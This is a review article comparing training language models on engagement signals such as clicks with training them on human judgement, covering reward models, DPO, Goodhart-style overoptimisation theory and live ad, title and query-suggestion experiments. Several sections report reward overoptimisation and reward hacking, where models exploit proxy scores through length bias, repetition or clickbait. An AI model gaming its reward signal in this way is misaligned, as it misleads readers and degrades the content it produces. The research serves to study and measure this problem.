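# Optimising generative models for engagement or for human judgement: what human evaluation of model-written content shows

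## Two ways to score what a model writes

Large language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text, now produce headlines, advertisements, social media posts and chat replies. After a model has learned to write from a large body of text, its developers usually train it further to score higher on some chosen measure. For text with an audience, the two obvious measures are engagement and human judgement. Engagement is the recorded behaviour of people who encounter the text, such as clicks, likes, watch time, conversation length and return visits. Human judgement is what people say when asked what they think of the text, and it covers several different things.

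Upworthy, an American news publisher, used to test several headlines for the same article on its readers. Sudhir (2026), in *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, gives two of these headlines for an article about the death penalty. One read "$3 Million Is What It Takes For A State To Legally Kill Someone". It got 19 clicks from 3,017 showings, or 0.63%. The other began by saying that executing innocent people is reason enough to end the death penalty, and finished with "But This?" It got 26 clicks from 2,974 showings, or 0.87%.

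Clicks can be counted, but which headline is better depends on what one wants from a headline. The $3 million version gives the reader a fact, while the other doesn't say what "this" is, and an editor could reasonably prefer the fact and accept fewer clicks. The gap of seven clicks is also weak evidence that one headline is more attractive than the other. A standard test for comparing two proportions gives p ≈ 0.27, meaning that two equally attractive headlines would produce a gap at least this wide about 27% of the time.

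Other Upworthy pairs are less ambiguous. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, keep only pairs whose click rates differ at the 5% significance level. In one pair, "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree." had a click rate of 1.20%, while "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?", which names the superhero and the illness, had a rate of 0.27%. Readers may dislike clickbait, as Jung and An remark, and still click it.

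### What a click records

An impression is one showing of an item to one person. The click-through rate, or CTR, is clicks divided by impressions. An A/B test assigns people at random to different versions and compares what they do, so a difference too large to be due to chance comes from the versions rather than from who saw them.

*LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) points out that Upworthy's readers saw only the headline, sometimes with an image, before they decided whether to click. A click on a headline is therefore a guess about an article the reader hasn't read, and it counts the same whether the reader is later glad or regrets it.

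Engagement measures can also conflict with one another. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), written by a group of platform practitioners and academics, reports that YouTube switched in 2012 from maximising clicks to a mix of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but over the longer run more users kept coming back. (The paper counts return visits as retention, not engagement, because returning is a choice about the platform rather than a single item.) In advertising, clicks are a stand-in for purchases. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) says that the true goal is purchases per impression, but that it uses click-through rate because purchases are too rare to give a steady signal.

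### What people mean by human judgement

Researchers collect judgements as pairwise preferences, where a rater chooses between two texts shown together, or as quality ratings, where a rater scores a text on a named property such as accuracy, clarity or faithfulness to the source. The two formats can give different results for the same texts. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people score chat replies one at a time from 1 to 7, on a mixture of accuracy, coherence, harmlessness and personal judgement, and separately had people compare the same replies in pairs. The ordering implied by the scores differed from the direct choice in 58% of 500 comparisons. That is a lot of disagreement, although many of these cases were a tie in one format and a preference in the other, not outright reversals, because "equal" was an allowed answer.

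The question matters at least as much as the format, and at least four different questions pass for human judgement.

One kind of human judgement is stated attraction, where people say which item they would click or which catches their eye. Of all the questions one could ask, this should match clicks most closely. Ye and colleagues showed pairs of Upworthy headlines to two groups of students, 202 and 339 of them, and asked them to pick the more attractive headline in each pair. When the click-through rates (CTRs) differed significantly, the students picked the headline with the higher CTR 45.2% and 51.6% of the time, and Ye and colleagues judged neither figure distinguishable from guessing. However, the students were not Upworthy's readers, and the headlines were about ten years old. More importantly, a typical headline in the archive has a CTR of around 1%, so a headline wins by attracting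 a few more people in every thousand, whereas a survey gives equal weight to the great majority who would have clicked neither. The result is therefore good evidence that one person's stated attraction poorly predicts a crowd's clicks, but much weaker evidence that people misreport their own behaviour.

Overall preference is a broader measure, for which the rater takes everything into account and says which version they would rather have. A change can raise a narrower score and still lower overall preference. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertisements inside chatbot answers, had raters judge visibility, likelihood of clicking and overall preference separately. When the advertisement was unlabelled, moving it earlier in the answer raised visibility by 0.666 on the benchmark's scale and lowered overall preference by 0.150. The raters' stated likelihood of clicking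 tracked their overall preference more closely than it tracked visibility. People seem to answer survey questions about clicking partly by saying what they like, which matters when those answers are used in place of actual clicks.

Rated quality concerns the text, not the rater's tastes. Cunningham and colleagues define a quality metric as a score that an item keeps no matter who is looking at it. Their example is Google, which pays raters to label search results according to written guidelines. For a headline, the natural property to rate is faithfulness to the article. A rater must read the article to score that, whereas a person deciding whether to click has not read it yet.

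Another human judgement is satisfaction after reading or use. Platforms ask users whether a post was worth their time, or how they feel about the service as a whole. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content" (quoted by Cunningham and colleagues). Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, similarly found that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based ranking selected for them. Satisfaction is probably the judgement most people have in mind when they object to optimising for clicks, but it is the hardest to collect in quantity. Surveys reach a small fraction of users, and one platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its models' predictions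 of survey answers typically correlate with the real answers at only about 0.2.

Some judgements don't fit neatly into any of these descriptions. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young American adults designed news feeds for imagined people, based on their own stated values. The resulting feeds are closer to views about what someone ought to read than to reports of enjoyment. The title's terms come from economics, where stated preferences are what people say they want and revealed preferences are what their behaviour implies they want.

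### From labels to a trained model

Clicks and judgements can both train a model, and the usual recipe starts from pairs. For a prompt $x$, say an article with an instruction to write its headline, the developers have a winning text $y_w$ and a losing text $y_l$. The Bradley-Terry model turns such pairs into scores. It comes from the statistics of choice, where, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, recount, researchers first used models of this family to study how people tell stimuli apart and how they choose between forms of city transport. It gives each text a score $r(x,y)$, the reward, and sets the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ at

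$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give each text an even chance. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Developers then train a separate network, the reward model, to give scores under which the recorded winners are as probable as possible. In practice they minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all the pairs.

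The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every headline for the same article changes no probability, so a reward model built from comparisons can rank those headlines but can't measure whether any of them is good. Reducing a test to a winner and a loser also discards the margin. The death-penalty pair, seven clicks apart, gets the same label as the Batman pair, where one CTR is more than four times the other. Losing the margin seems to reduce accuracy only slightly when the headlines' click rates clearly differ. Jung and An trained one model on win-or-lose labels and another on counts of impressions and clicks. On 2,892 later Upworthy pairs, the first picked the click winner 85.5% of the time and the second 87.4%.

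With a reward model in hand, developers adjust the writing model $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the average reward of what the model writes. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the new model's own texts, so it grows as the model comes to favour texts that the starting model would rarely have written. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and without some restraint the writing model can collapse onto a single high-scoring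 answer.

The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the trained model can move from the starting model. The best possible solution multiplies the starting model's probability for each text by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the total is one. Suppose two headlines were equally likely at the start and one scores a single point higher. At $\beta = 1$ the trained model writes the higher-scoring headline about 2.7 times as often as the other, and at $\beta = 0.1$ about 22,000 times as often. But $\beta$ limits only how far the model moves, so a shift towards clarity and an equally large shift towards clickbait incur the same penalty. Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2025) start from this limitation in *Why it Works*, a working paper on marketing content that also circulates as *From What Works to Why It Works*. They add written hypotheses about why readers engage, to steer the direction of the shift as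 well as its size.

Several algorithms solve this problem approximately. Zeng and colleagues present four common ones, PPO, REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO, as ways to pursue the same objective. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model and no new text generated during training. It relies on an observation by Rafailov and colleagues that the formula for the best solution can be rearranged to calculate a text's reward from how much more probable the trained model makes it than the starting model did, apart from a constant that is the same for every text answering that prompt. The constant cancels when two texts are compared, so DPO can train the writing model directly on the pairs. Each step raises the probability of the preferred text and lowers that of the other, and the step is larger when the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round.

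The method and code are the same wherever the labels come from. The "But This?" headline is $y_w$ if the labels are Upworthy's click results, but may well be $y_l$ if they are the choices of editors who prefer headlines with facts in them. Jiang and colleagues, who trained an advertising model for Meta on clicks, describe their method as the standard one with pairwise human feedback replaced by performance feedback. They argue that a CTR computed over thousands of impressions is less noisy than the opinions of a few annotators. That is surely right, but more impressions only give a more precise estimate of what people click, which may differ from what they would judge to be better.

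### Click wins and human wins

A version has a click win over another when it gets more engagement, whether from real people or only in a model's predictions, and any report of a click win should make clear which. A version has a human win when raters choose it more often than chance. A report of a human win should include what the raters were asked to do, because that can change the result. Bansal and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of several replies, and people then compared or scored the results. In direct comparisons, the replies picked by a reward model trained on comparisons beat the original model by 11.2 points, while those picked by a reward model trained on scores beat it by 5.3. When people scored replies one at a time, the reward model trained on scores did slightly better, with a margin of 5 points against 4.

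Crossing the two kinds of win gives four combinations.

| | Human win | Human loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Click win** | The new headline puts the article's point more vividly; more people click, and raters prefer it | The new headline hides the point; more people click, and raters prefer the old one |
| **Click loss** | The new headline tells readers so much that fewer need to click; raters prefer it | The new headline is garbled or off the subject; fewer people click, and raters prefer the old one |

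Real results are often less clear-cut, because either comparison can end in a draw. The answer can also depend on how long the experiment runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that removed some of the quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users, most importantly those against clickbait and pages built to carry advertisements. After a month these users were more active than everyone else, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active.

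Placing a trained model in the table requires both measurements on the same texts, but most studies are designed around one of them. Live experiments show model-written text to real audiences and record what they do. Some headline researchers, including Wang and colleagues, go further by training a model on recorded clicks and then asking human evaluators what they prefer. Other researchers replace the audience with language models prompted to play readers, customers or voters, so their results are only predictions of how people would behave. Comparisons of model predictions with recorded clicks, like Jung and An's, test how far such predictions can be trusted. For chat systems, engagement means how long people talk and whether they come back, and judgement means what they think of the replies. Theoretical work examines the conditions under which a gain in clicks should bring better writing.

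## Why more clicks can mean better or worse writing: the theory

### Quality plus lure

Suppose a headline's pull on readers, $C$, has two parts:

$$C = Q + L.$$

$Q$ is quality, as someone who had read the article would rate it. $L$ is lure, meaning whatever else attracts clicks, such as a withheld fact or an exaggerated threat. Choose units in which $Q$ has variance 1 across the headlines a model might write for an article. Let $L$ have standard deviation $s$, and let $r$ be the correlation between $Q$ and $L$. If the two are jointly normal, then for every point by which selection raises average $C$, average quality changes by

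$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Q,C)}{\mathrm{Var}(C)} = \frac{1+rs}{1+2rs+s^2}.$$

The denominator is a variance, so quality rises only if $1+rs$ is positive. The same condition applies to training with a KL penalty, because with $C$ as the reward, the best solution described earlier shifts average quality by $(1+rs)/\beta$.

With $r=0$ and $s=1$, half of any gain in $C$ comes from quality. Picking the best of ten drafts by $C$ raises $C$ by 2.18 points on average and $Q$ by 1.09. With $r=-0.6$ and $s=2$, $1+rs$ is $-0.2$, so the same selection raises $C$ by 2.48 points on average but lowers $Q$ by 0.19.

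A negative correlation alone does not make quality fall. At $r=-0.6$ and $s=1$, half of the gain still comes from quality, and quality starts to fall only once $s$ passes about 1.67. The damage therefore depends on how much lure varies compared with quality. Training can change that if the model learns stronger tricks, as may happen when the word "shocking" spreads through a trained model's headlines.

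Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) describe the case $r=0$ in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They call it regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. In this case, quality grows more slowly than the score but never falls.

The conclusion changes if lure is sometimes extreme, which is rare under a normal distribution. Suppose that one headline in 1,000, regardless of quality, has 10 points of lure and the rest have none. Keeping every headline with $C$ above 2 keeps the top 2.4%, whose average quality is 2.27 points above the mean. Raising the cutoff to 4 keeps 0.1%. Nearly all of these headlines pass because of their lure, and their average quality is only 0.13 points above the mean.

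A heavy-tailed lure has outliers like this at every scale. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) defines a heavy tail as one that shrinks more slowly than any exponential, and argues that a KL penalty doesn't solve the problem. A model that puts a small share $\varepsilon$ of its output on texts that the starting model writes with probability $\delta$ adds at most about $\varepsilon\log(1/\delta)$ to its KL divergence. If those texts have lure $\ell$, its score rises by about $\varepsilon\ell$. With a heavy tail, $\log(1/\delta)$ grows more slowly than $\ell$, so the more extreme the texts, the less KL divergence the model needs for each point of score.

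According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), selection stays useful if quality has a heavier tail than error, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail gets heavier. Quality and error don't have to be independent for this to happen. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, construct a case of overoptimisation in which the two are dependent and only the error has a heavy tail. Click rates can't exceed 100%, so a truly heavy tail can arise only in a reward model's scores, which have no ceiling. The one-in-a-thousand lure can arise without a heavy tail and is probably the more realistic worry for headlines.

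### Readers with two minds

In this arithmetic lure is merely useless to readers. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how it can hurt them, even on a platform that only wants to make them happy. Their reader has a considered side, system 2, and an impulsive side, system 1. System 2 decides whether to visit. It gets value $\bar v$ from each item while its interest lasts, and after each item that interest survives with probability $q$. Every item also costs $W$, the value of doing something else. System 1 carries the reader on to the next item with probability $p$, whether or not system 2 has had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ moreishness. For a reader who visits, the expected session length $T$ and net value $S$ are

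$$T=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad S=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

If $S$ would be negative, the reader stays away. With $W=1$, $\bar v=3$ and $q=0.5$, the formulas give:

| Moreishness $p$ | Items consumed | Net value to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Engagement triples while the reader's benefit falls to zero, and then the reader quits. A platform that raised $q$ instead would also see longer sessions, but its readers would be happier. The platform could not tell from session length alone which change it had made.

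More moreish items may also be better, so moreishness is not always bad. If value rises with moreishness as $\bar v = 3+2p$, for example, readers do best at $p=0.5$, where they read three items and get a net value of 5. Engagement peaks near $p=0.88$, where they read 9.5 items and get a net value of zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the best for the reader, it must be either more moreish than the best content or both longer-lasting and less valuable per item. A series of instructional videos where one short video would do is an example of the second case. They also show that maximising engagement still serves users when nothing on offer is very moreish and all items have roughly equal value. If every item is worth exactly 3 and $p$ never exceeds 0.05, maximising engagement leaves the reader worse off by at most about 0.16 on the table's scale.

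A platform could find out which situation it is in by surveying people after their sessions. Satisfaction that rises with session length and then falls suggests that the content is valuable but hard to stop reading. The model assumes that readers correctly predict how long they will get stuck. Someone who underestimates $p$ could keep visiting even though the visits leave them worse off, and the sudden quitting that serves as a warning sign would come late or never.

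### Writers who compete for clicks

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, add the people who make the content. Each creator chooses an amount of quality $x$ and of clickbait $g$ for a single piece. The platform shows each user the piece with the highest engagement score among those the user would accept, and creators value being shown. In the simplest example, engagement is $x+g$ and the creator's cost is $x+\gamma g$, with $\gamma$ below 1, so clickbait is the cheaper way to gain engagement. The user's utility is

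$$u = x - \frac{g}{t} + u_0,$$

where $t$ is tolerance for clickbait and $u_0$ is the value of a piece made with no effort. Users reject anything with negative utility.

If all users are alike, quality and clickbait rise together, because a creator who adds clickbait eventually has to add quality too, or users will leave. $r$ is then positive across the platform, and the most engaging pieces have the most quality. Users are no better off, because the clickbait cancels the benefit. When clickbait takes no effort and $u_0$ is positive, competition drives users' utility down to zero. Showing pieces at random would leave users with $u_0$, since creators would have no reason to add quality or clickbait. A human rating of quality alone could therefore improve while readers' overall experience got worse.

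When clickbait takes more effort to produce, the average quality that identical users consume falls, because creators put effort into clickbait that they would have put into quality. When users differ widely in tolerance, ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement. But in a variant about video watching, with two types of user whose tolerances are not too far apart, ranking by engagement can leave users better off than random recommendations.

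The empirical support is thin. In survey data from 1,730 people on tweets in feeds ranked by engagement, Immorlica and colleagues find a rank correlation of 0.13 between how angry a tweet's author seemed and how many likes the tweet had. They use likes as a proxy for quality, but likes are also a form of engagement.

### Training past the peak

In both economic models, the platform measures engagement correctly. Language models are usually trained to maximise a reward model's estimate, which adds another source of error. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) provided the first evidence of this from human raters. Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then trained writing models against it with KL penalties of different strengths. Labellers compared the models' summaries with reference summaries. Light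 optimisation improved the summaries, but with more optimisation people liked them less, and eventually the reward model's scores correlated negatively with human preference.

That experiment didn't use clicks, so a reward model built from human judgement can fail in the same way. One of the reward model's biases was towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human evaluators.

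Gao and colleagues measured the curve in detail. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the human, and they trained smaller reward models on its choices. Writing $D$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that the true score followed

$$R = D(a - bD)\ \text{ for best-of-}n, \qquad R = D(a - b\log D)\ \text{ for reinforcement learning.}$$

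Best-of-$n$ means generating $n$ texts and keeping the one that the reward model scores highest. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $D=a/2b$. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so their curves peaked later and higher. More training data also helped. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier on the same curve, although Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings. They attribute the fall after the peak mainly to texts unlike those the reward model was trained on.

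DPO has the same problem, although it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's choices as the true score. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the decline can begin before the model has seen all its training data once.

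### Where the curve turns now

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists four ways quality can change as optimisation continues: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. A reward model that overrates every text by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks the texts correctly. Errors among the top-scoring texts matter most. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) analyses different error patterns and finds that such errors make the win rate collapse as KL divergence grows, while a reward model that ranks only the best 10% correctly comes close to the ideal curve at moderate KL.

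The amount of training data also affects where the peak lies. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive that the best attainable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. The KL allowance should therefore grow with $\log M$. By this rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the useful allowance but raises the best gain by only about 41%.

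Their experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 candidate answers per prompt. For the smallest reward model, the predicted form explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, but growth in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$ explained only 80.3%. The judge was again a model, with 70 billion parameters, so gain could peak at a different point for human readers.

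Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, do use human ratings to try to predict the start of the curve before any training. They have several people rate a sample of texts, then approximate the human gain at KL divergence $K$ as $A\sqrt{K}+BK$. $A$ is $\sqrt2$ times the covariance between score and human rating, divided by the standard deviation of the score. $B$ describes the first bend in the curve. For the normal examples above, $B$ is zero, and $A$ is 1 in the harmless case and about $-0.18$ in the harmful one. So a developer could estimate the sign of $1+rs$ by having people rate a few hundred headlines that already have click scores.

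On held-out texts, the forecasts beat simpler ones that ignored the bend or relied only on how consistent the raters were. However, Choi and colleagues checked them only up to a KL divergence of 0.10. Choosing the better of two drafts already gives a KL divergence of 0.19 by the usual formula for best-of-$n$, $\log n-(n-1)/n$. When they trained models with DPO, the gain measured by another reward model was about half the idealised gain at the same KL. For stronger training, nothing yet replaces having people rate the model's output at several stages.

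Gao, Aouad and their colleagues study the gap between a reward model and the choices it was trained to predict. More click data can narrow that gap for a model trained on clicks, but it can't narrow the gap between clicks and readers' judgement. In the example with $r=-0.6$ and $s=2$, a perfect click predictor would still choose worse headlines.

### Clicks the wording did not earn

Click data can also be misleading about which wording attracts clicks. Most companies have far more ordinary logs than A/B tests, and in a log, clicks caused by the topic, the audience or the time of day may be wrongly attributed to the wording, a problem statisticians call confounding. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) gives the example of Airbnb listings. Titles containing "affordable" may go with more bookings because cheap places get more bookings, and a model trained on such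 records might then call a luxury villa affordable.

Loghmani demonstrated the effect with answers from a question-and-answer site for academics, where posts score higher early in the week. He added "Happy Monday!" to every answer posted on a Monday and trained a small model with DPO to prefer higher-scoring answers. In pairs with exactly one Monday answer, that answer scored higher barely more than half the time (958 wins to 887 losses). The share of the model's answers containing "Happy" rose from 13.7% before DPO, about the one in seven expected from one Monday a week, to 21.2% afterwards.

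Confounded click data can still help predict which headline will win an A/B test. Loghmani imitated an ordinary log by keeping one randomly chosen headline from each Upworthy test, then trained a model on it to predict click rates. The model scored 0.74 at picking the winners of held-out tests, compared with 0.82 for a model trained on the full test data, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The log had about 26% as many headlines as the full data, so confounding may not explain the whole gap.

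His correction, DeconfoundLM, treats the recorded outcome as a sum:

$$y = g(\text{text, other features}) + h(\text{confounders}) + \text{noise}.$$

An A/B test shows both headlines to the same audience at the same time, so subtracting one result from the other cancels $h$. Logged data has no such pairs, so DeconfoundLM estimates $h$, subtracts it from each outcome and trains the reward model on what is left. To estimate $h$, Loghmani uses an instrumental variable, which is a variable that affects the outcome only by shifting the confounder.

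He tested the method on simulated engagement with sports headlines, where positive sentiment stood for quality and the popularity of the teams was the confounder. In the harder version, popularity fell as sentiment rose, which hid almost all of the benefit of positive wording. Training on the raw outcomes left average sentiment at 0.49, about where it had started, and nearly doubled the mentions of popular East Coast teams. Giving the reward model popularity as an extra input raised average sentiment only to 0.52. DeconfoundLM raised it to 0.85, close to the 0.88 from training on true sentiment with some noise.

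The simulation suits the method because the confounder is known, measured and additive. Confounding is harder to remove from real logs. Loghmani notes that Upworthy's monthly swings in click rate may partly reflect changes of editor. If so, subtracting the monthly effect would also remove some real effects of the writing. Even a perfect correction would only isolate the clicks caused by the wording, including those caused by clickbait.

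## Live experiments with models trained on clicks

### AdLlama at Meta

Meta's Text Generation tool suggests variations on ads that Facebook advertisers have written. Advertisers can use, edit or ignore the suggestions, or ask for more, and can run up to five versions of the text in one ad. Meta's delivery system then shows the best-performing versions more often. The tool launched in November 2023 with a model trained to imitate a curated set of rewritten ads. Jiang and colleagues then trained a successor, AdLlama, on clicks, using a method they call reinforcement learning with performance feedback.

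The click data came from an older Meta tool that lets advertisers try several human-written texts in an otherwise identical ad, with the same image, title and target audience. The dataset included only English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 impressions. These texts formed about 7 million pairs, in which the text with the higher click-through rate counts as the winner. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on these pairs picked the winner in about 57% of pairs not used in training.

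That is not much better than a coin toss, but noisy labels explain part of the shortfall. Suppose two texts have true CTRs of 3.0% and 3.3%, and each gets 2,000 impressions. The worse text will record the higher rate about 29% of the time, so even a perfect judge of wording would agree with the labels in only about 71% of such pairs. The two texts in a pair may also have reached different people, because the older tool steers impressions towards promising texts while it tests them. More impressions would reduce the noise but would not correct for any difference in audience.

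Jiang and colleagues then used the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO to raise the reward model's score, starting from an imitation model with 7 billion parameters. They added the usual KL penalty, and a length penalty because the model tended to write ads that were too long. The score rose reliably, but after a certain number of training steps the text became irrelevant or repetitive, which they attributed to overoptimisation. To choose which saved version of the model to use, they monitored training with another reward model, trained on a different part of the data, and with small-scale human preference labelling. Human judgement therefore helped to choose the model that went live, though they give no results for the labelling.

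For ten weeks from February 16, 2024, Jiang and colleagues randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or an improved imitation model, and the advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. The click-through rate (CTR) was 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.0296), at roughly 3.3% versus 3.1%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so the test is decent evidence of a gain, but the size of the gain is very uncertain. Without adjustment for differences between advertisers, the CTR was 3.44% with AdLlama and 3.04% with the imitation model, a gap of about 13%.

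AdLlama's wording may not explain the whole increase in CTR. Advertisers who had AdLlama created 18.5% more variations (19.9 on average, compared with 16.8), while the number of ads did not change. More variations give Meta's delivery system more to choose from, which could raise CTR even if the average AdLlama text were no more attractive than the average imitation text. Because the experiment randomised advertisers rather than texts, it measures the effect of giving advertisers AdLlama. Meta needs to know that effect, but it is not quite the same as the effect of the wording on readers.

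Jiang and colleagues interpret the extra variations as a sign that advertisers were more satisfied with the suggestions. Advertisers know the product and are responsible for the ad, but the number of variations measures their judgement only indirectly, because it includes variations they wrote or heavily edited themselves. More importantly, advertisers may be happy with a pushy ad that readers resent, and the study did not ask readers for their opinion. It also does not report purchases, although Jiang and colleagues regard CTR as a proxy for them.

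### Product titles that compete with human ones

AdLlama was tested against another model. In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) instead tested generated product titles against human-written ones on a large shopping platform. In their first attempt, they trained a model with DPO on 50,000 pairs from live tests, and its titles beat the human-written ones for only 42.1% of products.

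The researchers blamed monotonous candidate titles and noisy click data. To show the effect of noise, they trained separate models on products with few and many page views, then had each predict the winners among heavily viewed products. The model trained on products with at most 100 views was right 52.3% of the time, and the one trained on products with more than 500 was right 57.6% of the time.

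Their improved method, CTOP, generates varied titles by imitating the styles of five exemplary titles, one at a time. To deal with noise, it runs each live test twice in parallel with identical settings. Every generated title that beats the human one becomes the preferred title in a training pair. A pair gets more weight if the CTR gap is large, and half the weight if the parallel test did not confirm the order. Chen and colleagues trained on 500,000 such pairs, then tested one title per product on a million new products for two weeks, using 5% of the platform's traffic.

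| How the model produced its titles | Win rate against human titles | Change in CTR |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, no further training | 41.0% | −9.83% |
| Imitating the style of one exemplary title | 48.7% | −0.6% |
| Fine-tuning on each product's most-clicked generated title | 52.3% | +0.92% |
| Standard DPO on the click results | 56.0% | +3.48% |
| CTOP | 60.2% | +4.76% |

"Win rate" here means the share of products for which the generated title had a higher CTR than the human one. No rater compared the titles, so 60.2% does not mean that people preferred CTOP's title three times in five. Win rate also counts a tiny lead the same as a large one, and results for products with few views are mostly chance, which pulls every method towards 50%. The change in CTR is more informative. The prompted model lost nearly a tenth of its clicks, so fluent text can't be assumed to sell. However, Qwen2.5-7B,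 the model behind every row, is small and dates from 2024, and a current model might do better with the same prompt.

The gain was also smaller in regular use. Across all of the platform's traffic, CTOP's titles raised CTR by 1.11% and revenue per thousand impressions by 1.02% over human titles. Chen and colleagues do not explain the drop from 4.76%. The extra revenue is only weak evidence that shoppers were happy with what they found, because if advertisers pay per click, revenue rises with clicks regardless of what shoppers do next.

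Chen and colleagues describe the human-written titles as informative but stuffed with keywords, and their own as concise and more engaging. They support this with examples rather than ratings. Shoppers might well agree, or they might want the details the shorter titles left out.

### Suggested questions in chat assistants

Chat assistants often follow an answer with suggestions that the user can tap to continue. Two Chinese companies used click data to train models to write these suggestions, with different results.

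In *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search*, Min, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models to write suggestions for Baidu's assistant, at first treating clicked suggestions as preferred and unclicked ones as rejected. On general follow-up questions, DPO and two related methods, KTO and SimPO, lowered CTR by 1.4% to 1.7%, while simply imitating the clicked suggestions raised it by 4.6%. In another task, where users tap short instructions to refine a piece of writing, only KTO lowered CTR. Raw clicks therefore seem to be an unreliable training signal, though not a consistently bad one. A suggestion may go unclicked because of its position, and a user who taps one suggestion has not necessarily judged the others to be worse.

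Min and colleagues then trained a separate model to predict CTR from the conversation, the user's profile and the suggestion's position. DPO on these predictions did much better, raising CTR by 60% for follow-up questions and 26% for writing instructions. But diversity scores fell from 85.6 to 65.7 and from 81.4 to 59.4, respectively. They explain that suggestions with high CTRs tend to share the same patterns, which the model learns to repeat.

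To fix this, they added pairs of lists with similar predicted CTRs but different diversity, and trained the model to prefer the more diverse list. The full system, which also updates the CTR predictor as the writing model changes, restored diversity to 86.0 and 82.1 and raised the CTR gains to 70% and 31%. Removing the diversity training slightly reduced CTR, so some variety appears to help attract clicks.

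GPT-4o, rather than people, scored diversity and relevance. It is also unclear whether the gains in click-through rate (CTR) were measured from real users' clicks. Min and colleagues mention large-scale online experiments, but the test set they describe is 10,000 logged queries. If the figures came from the CTR predictor, the model did well on much the same score it was trained to maximise.

ByteDance's experiment is clearer and includes human judgement. In *From Clicks to Preference*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several versions of a suggestion model on Cici, the company's assistant, giving each version 5% of user traffic for seven days. The baseline was a model that relied on a carefully written prompt. For each of 100 conversations, a language model also scored how many of the three suggestions were useful, and six human experts reviewed the scores.

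| Training | Extra useful suggestions across 100 conversations | Change in live CTR |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating whole groups in which a user clicked something | +29 | +11.27% |
| Imitating suggestions from a larger model trained on clicked ones | +39 | +24.73% |
| Further imitation of the suggestions a click-trained reward model scored highest | +65 | +30.40% |
| Reinforcement learning with a Bradley-Terry reward model | +74 | +31.20% |
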